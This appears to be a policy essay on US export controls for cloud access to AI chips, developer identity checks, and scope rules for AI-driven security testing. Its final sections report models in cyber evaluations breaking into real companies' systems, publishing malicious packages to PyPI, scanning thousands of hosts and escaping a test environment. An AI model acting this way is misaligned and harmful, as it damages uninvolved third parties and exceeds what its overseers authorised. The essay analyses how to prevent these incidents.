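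The rule also covers computing that reaches these companies indirectly. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the preamble applies this to a customer from another country that trains a model for a covered company, takes part in the training, or merely provides models to one. The last case could affect many ordinary businesses. For example, a Malaysian start-up might rent the Johor firm's chips to run a chatbot and have a company in Shanghai among its subscribers.

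The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the system can't generate text, images or software.

Under the EAR, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre starts providing restricted access with chips it already has, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence even if the chips don't move. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips.

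### Calculating aggregate TPP

A chip's TPP is

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

where *M* is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers used. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An H100 can do about 494.75 trillion of them per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

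The National Law Review has worked out how much hardware it takes to exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The Johor firm's 1,024 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 16.2 million, so renting the whole cluster to one covered customer would put the firm well above the threshold. Selat's 512 chips total 8.1 million, so renting to Selat alone would keep the firm below it.

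Suppose the Johor firm has two unrelated covered customers with 400 chips each. Each has access to 6.3 million, and together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule is unclear on whether to add them. The rule refers to access for "companies", in the plural, which favours adding them. If they aren't added, a Chinese group could also split its work among several firms whose connection nobody had found. But BIS says it wants to stop these companies from training advanced models, and two unrelated customers can't combine their chips to train one. The firm would be wise to add them until BIS says otherwise.

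The rule adds up a customer's access across linked data centres, so spreading work over several linked sites doesn't lower the total. Data centres are linked if physical or digital connections let them share resources and balance workloads. A covered customer with 400 chips in Johor and 400 in a linked hall in Batam has access to a total processing performance of 12.7 million.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold appears to ignore how long a customer has the chips. A covered customer that rented all 1,024 chips for a weekend would exceed it, while one that rented 700 for a year would stay below it, despite getting about 125 times as much computing. Short rentals are common, and an operator that checked its totals once a month could miss one that exceeded the threshold.

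### Why sellers must ask about the data centre's customers

A chip seller normally knows the data centre but not the people who rent from it. Note 3 to section 744.24 therefore expects the seller to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, and to be able to give it to BIS. If Nvidia were selling more chips to the Johor firm, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Nvidia asks the firm how it checks its customers, and whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them.
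2. The firm provides its findings, and Nvidia keeps them in case BIS asks.
3. If the firm can't or won't provide enough information, Nvidia has a red flag, a warning sign that it must resolve before going ahead.
4. If it sells anyway without resolving the red flag or getting a licence, BIS presumes that it knew about the restricted use.
5. If it sells lawfully without a licence, it tells the firm that any later change to a restricted use will need one.

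General BIS guidance already treats a customer's reluctance to discuss a product's end use as a red flag. The new rule specifies what the seller has to ask and what happens if the customer doesn't answer. Without the presumption, a seller could be best off asking nothing, since the government would then have to prove that the seller knew. But the presumption treats an honest operator that can't answer the same as an evasive one. A data centre may have promised its customers confidentiality, or may rent to a reseller that won't name its own customers.

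The question in Note 3 is also wider than the test for a licence. Suppose a Shenzhen investor owns 10 per cent of a Malaysian company. The data centre has to mention the investor, but the company's ultimate parent may still be in Malaysia. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) argues that the note seems to extend the idea of an ultimate parent from ownership to control. If so, a seller needs to find out what the investor can decide as well as how many shares it has.

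Under this procedure, the data centre both makes the claim and is the main source of evidence for it. A firm's refusal to answer creates a presumption against the seller, but an invented list of clean customers doesn't, unless something else makes the seller suspicious. A careful seller should therefore check that the list is accurate.

### Existing contracts and new chips for Malaysia

Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that operators need the licence by that date, not just a pending application. An operator that continues without one may lose access to future exports.

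The rule doesn't define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the term to mean more than 12 million TPP, the threshold used elsewhere in the section. On that reading, the Johor firm could keep Selat as its only covered customer without a licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift, so an operator may not know exactly what it is asking permission to do.

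The Johor firm's location is also a problem, because the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customers are. US companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents and the number of chips. A different article in the National Law Review (2026) says BIS will consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when deciding on applications, so even complete and accurate customer records wouldn't guarantee the Johor firm its next shipment. Chips already on their way on 19 November could still arrive under the old rules if the delivery took no more than 30 days.

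### Can BIS regulate computing that someone rents abroad?

The EAR cover goods, software and technology. In guidance quoted by WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that the EAR didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the provider wasn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law.

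The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, gives the vote as 369 to 22. But the bill hasn't become law, and WilmerHale doubts that, without it, BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

BIS can reply that section 744.24 regulates hardware, since the licence is for exporting or transferring a chip and the customers' identity matters only because it determines what the chip is used for. Export rules have long restricted goods according to their use, so this argument is strong when Nvidia ships a new server to Johor. It is much weaker when the server has been there for two years and only the rental contract is new. BIS then has to call the change of use a transfer, although the chip has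 neither moved nor changed hands. An operator with no plans to buy US chips again has the most reason to challenge that in court.

### Was renting already illegal?

The preamble also reinterprets the 2023 rule. As Holland & Knight quotes it, BIS says the words "for an entity" always covered Chinese companies that bought chips through someone else or were the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user of a data centre, as well as companies that received the chips or used them directly. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

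Under this reading, some rentals that companies considered lawful in 2024 were violations. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. The critics have a good case, because BIS's own advice on computing services suggested otherwise. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes guidance issued on 31 May 2026 under which, until further notice, genuine data-centre operators complying with the EAR did not have to stop using their chips. An operator could easily have taken that as permission to continue.

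Some evidence also supports the government. When it issued the May guidance on sales to Chinese companies' branches abroad, a BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the licence requirements had been "in place since 2023". In an earlier paper on red flags, BIS said it had expanded its controls partly because Chinese companies were getting access to data centres with advanced chips. That shows BIS was worried about remote access, but the 2023 rule did not state a 50 per cent test. It would be fair to apply the new reading only to what companies did after November 2026, although BIS hasn't promised to do so.

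A customer can meet one test without meeting the other. Selat's 512 chips are exactly half of the Johor cluster, so Selat is not a primary user under BIS's definition. It would become one if it rented one more chip, even though its 8.1 million TPP would still be far below the threshold in section 744.24. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, a covered customer with 1,000 would have a tenth of the computing but would exceed the 12 million TPP threshold.

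Nvidia reportedly sets a 51 per cent condition for its customers. If this means that companies outside the covered group must use at least 51 per cent of a data centre's computing, it would prevent any covered customer from being the primary user. But it would do little to satisfy section 744.24, because the remaining 49 per cent of a 10,000-chip data centre comes to 77.6 million TPP, more than six times the threshold.

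### Chips inside the United States

A covered company can still rent chips in the United States without triggering section 744.24, because a chip installed there hasn't been exported. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore have to turn away a customer that a data centre in Texas can accept. The rule also applies to data centres that US companies run abroad.

BIS bases this on the limits of export law, and there is also a practical argument for it. US authorities can demand records from an American data centre or shut down an account there much more easily than they can in Johor, but they have to know which account to look at. The 2024 proposal to make US cloud providers identify their foreign customers would have helped, but it never took effect. Without such a duty, a Chinese company that wants to train a large model may face fewer questions in the United States than abroad.

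### The burden on operators

Operators have to work out how much computing each covered customer can use at every linked site, and update the figure as customers join or leave. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects many operators to renegotiate contracts, because existing ones may not entitle them to information about their customers' customers. The 90 days include Christmas and the Lunar New Year holidays, when many offices in Malaysia and Singapore close.

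BIS would say that this work belongs with the operator, the only party in the chain with the contracts, bills and login records. I have no easy answer to the cost, but much of it depends on whether separate customers are counted together. If they aren't, an operator can concentrate on the few that rent 758 or more H100s, but if they are, even a customer with one server matters, because a hundred such customers could together exceed the threshold.

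### The January 2026 conditions on sales to China

Ten months earlier, BIS had made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some of the same chips directly. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that BIS would consider applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, as it had before.

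BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions on chip sales to China. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance, and a seller can send China at most half the volume it sells to US customers. The buyer must also have adequate security and know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, because it could otherwise rent the chips to someone it isn't allowed to supply.

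The buyer must vet its own customers and remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). According to the Federal Register, the application must also list remote users from eight named countries. The applicant must also affirm that no military user and no company on certain US blacklists will get remote access, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

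An affirmation gives the government someone to prosecute if it is false, but it covers a data centre in China that the applicant doesn't run, and US inspectors would need the Chinese government's cooperation to check it. The laboratory test is much better evidence for its own purpose, because the laboratory can measure a chip before it ships, while nobody can test a future customer in advance.

### Showing that no customer is covered

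The Johor firm says it rents nothing to companies owned from China, which is very hard to prove because it is a claim about every customer. But section 744.24 allows the firm to have covered customers if it keeps their access at or below 12 million TPP. The firm can support a claim that it meets this limit by showing who uses its chips.

Suppose the firm has *N* H100s, and a verifier has confirmed that customers outside the covered group have exclusive use of *V* of them. Even if everyone else is covered, their access is at most

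(*N* − *V*) × 15,832

With *N* = 1,024, this stays below 12 million if *V* is at least 267, because the remaining 757 chips come to 11.98 million. The firm would need good files on the customers using 34 of its 128 servers, and could leave the rest unidentified without exceeding the threshold. To rule out a covered customer with more than half the computing, it would need files covering 512 chips, or 64 servers. This approach works only if the firm has no linked data centres elsewhere, and it doesn't satisfy a seller's duty to ask who owns the other customers.

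For the customers it relies on, the firm should have register entries, ownership documents, contracts and proof of who pays. An auditor could then choose servers at random, ask which customer is using each one, and compare the answer with the server's login records and the bill. This would reveal a customer missing from the list more reliably than reading the list would. Usage data from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence might help show that a server was busy, but not who was using it. Login addresses that point to Shenzhen are useful evidence, but ones that point to Kuala Lumpur prove little, since a user in Shenzhen can connect through a computer there.

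Customers may not want a chip seller to see their names, especially if the seller also supplies their competitors. An independent auditor could examine the files and give the seller a signed statement of how many chips each category of customer uses, with the date and the method. BIS hasn't said whether it would accept this as "sufficient information", and the industry should ask during the comment period.

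Resale is harder to check. If a verified customer rents its 267 chips to someone else, or uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai, the firm sees no change in its servers or bills. The firm can forbid this in the contract and require the customer to keep records that an auditor may inspect. A firm that receives those records has a reasonable basis for believing there is no restricted use, although one dishonest customer could still make the calculation wrong.

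## Access to powerful models and permission to test systems

A company can use a powerful AI model without having any chips by opening an account with the model's developer. The developer then has to decide how much the customer may do. This decision matters most for models that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, because those abilities help both defenders and attackers. Someone also has to decide which systems the customer, or the model itself, may attack in a test.

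### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks. A customer may need one or both, depending on the product. For business verification, a company gives its legal name, address and official documents, and may have to show that the applicant is authorised to act for it. OpenAI may check this information against business and tax registers. For identity verification, one person photographs an original government ID and, if asked, takes a selfie.

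The identity check is weak evidence about the organisation. In *[Help] "Organization could not be verified"*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes getting an organisation verified, with no change to the company itself, by inviting an alternative account to join it and complete the check. But each person can verify only one account or organisation, so verifying a thousand organisations would take a thousand people's IDs.

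Even a perfect check on the customer doesn't show who is using the account. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. METR would have passed an identity check the whole time the attackers were using its key. Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), argues that companies therefore also need to look for abnormal activity on accounts they have already verified.

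### Trusted access for cyber work

OpenAI runs a separate programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for people who defend computer systems. It began in February 2026 with an automated identity check. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI later added higher levels of access for members who provide more evidence that they are genuine defenders. Companies can request access for a whole team.

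Individuals seeking OpenAI's trusted cyber access must pass government ID and know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Since 1 September 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which is a signing key stored in a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The device signs a new challenge at each login, so a stolen password is no longer enough to get in. Members without a passkey return to standard access.

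The help pages for OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* programme cover access to a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber and problems with a company's workspace (its shared ChatGPT area) or API organisation. OpenAI warns in its verification guide that approval for one workspace or organisation doesn't necessarily apply to another. Approval therefore applies to an account rather than to everything the company owns.

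### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic also looks at who owns the customer. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it announced that it would refuse companies controlled from places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The Decoder reports that the ban also covers indirect customers.

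Anthropic's rule would exclude Selat Compute, the invented company in Kuala Lumpur, because two Shenzhen companies own all of the firm that holds 60 per cent of it. The split between those two companies mattered under the US 50 per cent test, but Anthropic's rule counts both. If Selat's Malaysian founder raised his stake from 40 to 50 per cent, Selat would no longer be more than 50 per cent Chinese-owned, but it might still count as controlled from China.

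The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic finds out who owns a customer. Anthropic has also published little about its identity checks. In February 2026 it said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It didn't say what evidence it now requires.

| Check | What the developer verifies | What can change afterwards |
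|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business verification | The company's official details and the applicant's authority | The company's owners; the applicant's job |
| OpenAI, identity verification | One person's ID and face | The person leaves, or someone else uses the account |
| Trusted Access, individual member | The person's identity, and a passkey at login | The member lends the device, or malware steals the session after login |
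| Trusted Access, company | The company's case for access, for a particular workspace or API organisation | Which employees and contractors can use it |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Who owns and controls the company | The owners sell shares or make a private agreement about control |

None of these checks involves a domain name, which OpenAI checks separately when a developer submits an app. They also don't establish which systems a customer may attack, so a member who has passed all of OpenAI's checks could still direct a model to attack a stranger's server.

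### Fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, which Anthropic calls legitimate, but it says these companies broke its terms and its regional restrictions.

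Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages roughly 690 exchanges per account, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy customer.

According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts. The DeepSeek accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic says it traced requests to particular DeepSeek researchers through metadata, which also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and MiniMax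 moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also got round its restrictions, according to Just Security. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over what counts as copying and what is standard industry practice.

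Anthropic should be able to count accounts and exchanges accurately from its own records. Outsiders can't check its claims about who was behind them, because it hasn't published the underlying data. It also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls. Because the resellers mixed in other customers' requests, some of the 24,000 accounts may have served people who had nothing to do with copying.

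Stricter sign-up checks would make such a network more expensive, especially if each account needed a different person's ID, but they wouldn't stop resellers from using stolen accounts or paying real people to open new ones. Comparing payers and timing across accounts is the better defence, though it works only after the accounts have sent enough requests to reveal a pattern.

### What a tester should prove before an attack test

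Suppose the Johor firm hires a security company to test api.example.com, and the security company wants to use an AI agent to do the work. The security company needs evidence of three things before the agent sends its first request.

The tester can first issue fresh challenges to the domain and the cloud account to check that the firm currently controls the target.

The tester also needs to know that the person giving permission has the authority to do so. A web administrator may be able to publish a token but not be allowed to approve an attack on the company's systems. The tester should get written permission from a director, or from someone the director has named, and confirm it by calling a telephone number found independently. The company's contracts with a cloud provider or landlord may also forbid some kinds of test.

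Finally, the two sides have to agree on the exact scope. A scope of "all the firm's systems" is too vague, because the tester would have to guess which systems those are. A usable scope lists hostnames, network addresses and cloud resources, the permitted methods, the start and end times, and whom to call if something breaks. If an AI agent does the testing, the scope should also state whether the agent may use passwords it finds, open accounts with outside services or publish anything.

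The agent may then connect to an address *x* at time *t* only if

*x* ∈ *S*, *t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂ and *C*(*x*, *t*) = *P*

where *S* is the agreed list, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the start and end of the test, *C*(*x*, *t*) is whoever controls *x* at that moment, and *P* is the party that gave permission. The last condition matters because an address on the list can pass to another cloud customer before the test ends.

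A token at api.example.com can't replace this list. If the site is on a shared server, the firm can permit a test of its own website but not of the server itself. Overloading the server to see whether it fails could also take down other customers' sites. If the firm's payment page redirects visitors to a bank, the agent has to stop at the redirect, because only the bank can permit a test of its systems.

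### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had broken into real organisations during security tests. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, had built the test environments. Anthropic's models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into an invented company's machine and find hidden information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

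Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents after a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September.

In one incident, the invented company's name matched a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found the real company online instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In every run, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on.

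Checking who controlled the intended target wouldn't have prevented this. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the model had been given the addresses of the simulated machines inside Irregular's own network, so Irregular would have passed the check. Checking whether the invented name was a real domain probably would have prevented it. Irregular normally does this, but missed the domain because it wasn't widely known. A DNS lookup finds an active domain however obscure it is. Irregular now plans to check names again before each run, because someone can register a name after the test's designers choose it. Designers could also use names ending in .test, which nobody can register on the public internet, though a real company might still share the rest of the name.

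The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 is harder to prevent by checking targets, because the model didn't choose its victims. It found instructions telling the invented company's staff to install software that didn't exist. It then published malicious software under that name on PyPI, a public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

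A check before each new login might have stopped that last step, but the software had already run on other people's machines. To prevent the whole incident, the check would have had to cover ordinary public services such as PyPI as well as systems the model meant to attack. Checking that the software's name was unused would not have helped, because the model could publish under that name only because nobody else had taken it.

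In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others on the internet and broke into one company's application. Requiring permission for every new address would have stopped the scan at once, while checking the original target wouldn't have helped. The model stopped on its own after working out that it was in an unrelated cloud account. When Anthropic later reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

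Anthropic has published much less about the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026 after failing to abort its task. We don't know how the model found those systems, so we can't tell whether checking a name would have helped. Blocking every address outside the agreed list would probably have stopped the model.

### Meta and Google

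Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) said a configuration error by Irregular had let a Muse Spark model reach the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another company's security. An unnamed source cited by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model had also changed the company's internal systems.

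Irregular says Anthropic's disclosure and later ones, including Meta's, involve the same problem, which it traces to a single test scenario, the one whose invented name matched a real domain. If that is right, checking the name would probably have prevented Meta's case too. Huo (2026) points out in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* that Meta's own statement was too brief and vague to confirm this account.

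Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one company had the same name as the test's invented target, and that Gemini guessed a password to get in. Checking whether a real company already used the name would probably have prevented this. In the other two cases, Gemini searched the web for the target's name, found other companies' login details in public files and used them. A different name might have changed the search results, but it wouldn't have stopped Gemini from using whatever login details it found. Checking who controlled each system before logging in would have prevented that.

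Google confirmed these cases in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had stopped itself each time, and that the company hadn't needed to announce the cases because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a weak reason for not announcing them, since Gemini stopped only after entering systems without permission. Testers also can't rely on victims to report intrusions, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July hadn't noticed theirs.

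### Telling the model its scope

None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Clear instructions therefore help, but they aren't enough. Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about both figures because it isn't sure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

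A firewall outside the model's control should also enforce the list. This would have blocked the route the models took in Irregular's tests. A firewall is less reliable against a model that can attack it, and in a separate incident in July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

Some tests also need internet access to be realistic. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a test where the model took unauthorised actions. In such a test, the firewall can allow only a short list of outside addresses, and a person can check who controls each new address before approving it.

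### Who pays for strict checks

Strict checks also turn away honest people. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer says the identity check rejected his Taiwanese ID because it was in Chinese and his account was in English, and that he couldn't try again after correcting the account to match his passport. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result, although some customers can retry or appeal. Solo developers also can't ask a colleague to complete the check, as a large company can.

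Rejected customers keep the access they already had, so they mainly lose the newest models and features. This loss matters more to a security researcher than to someone who wants help with emails. UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* warns that companies may come to depend on a developer's access rules for their own defence. A hospital's security team could lose its best tool because of a failed ID check, while criminals get access through stolen accounts.

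People from excluded countries often can't tell whether they qualify for access. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, someone asks whether a Russian ID is acceptable. Another user replies that OpenAI's service isn't available in Russia, but can't say whether a Russian living elsewhere would pass, and suggests trying it. Anthropic's ownership rule is clearer but can be harsher. A Malaysian company that makes hospital software loses access if a Chinese company buys 51 per cent of it, even if its staff, customers and products stay the same. The rule may be justified for a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, but it is much harder to justify for one that drafts letters.

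Checks on test targets take less effort. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests that can include thousands of simulations, so nobody could telephone a director before each one. But software can look up every invented name and block every unlisted address within seconds. A call is necessary only when the target is real, and a tester attacking a real company should have time to make one.

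AI developers could use target checks to reduce the burden on small firms. If the Taiwanese developer can't pass the identity check but can prove that he controls his own server, OpenAI could let him use a restricted model to test only that server. The developer's firewall would have to enforce the limit, and OpenAI would have to ask him for new proof before each test. He could still lie about his name, but he couldn't use that access to attack anyone else's server.
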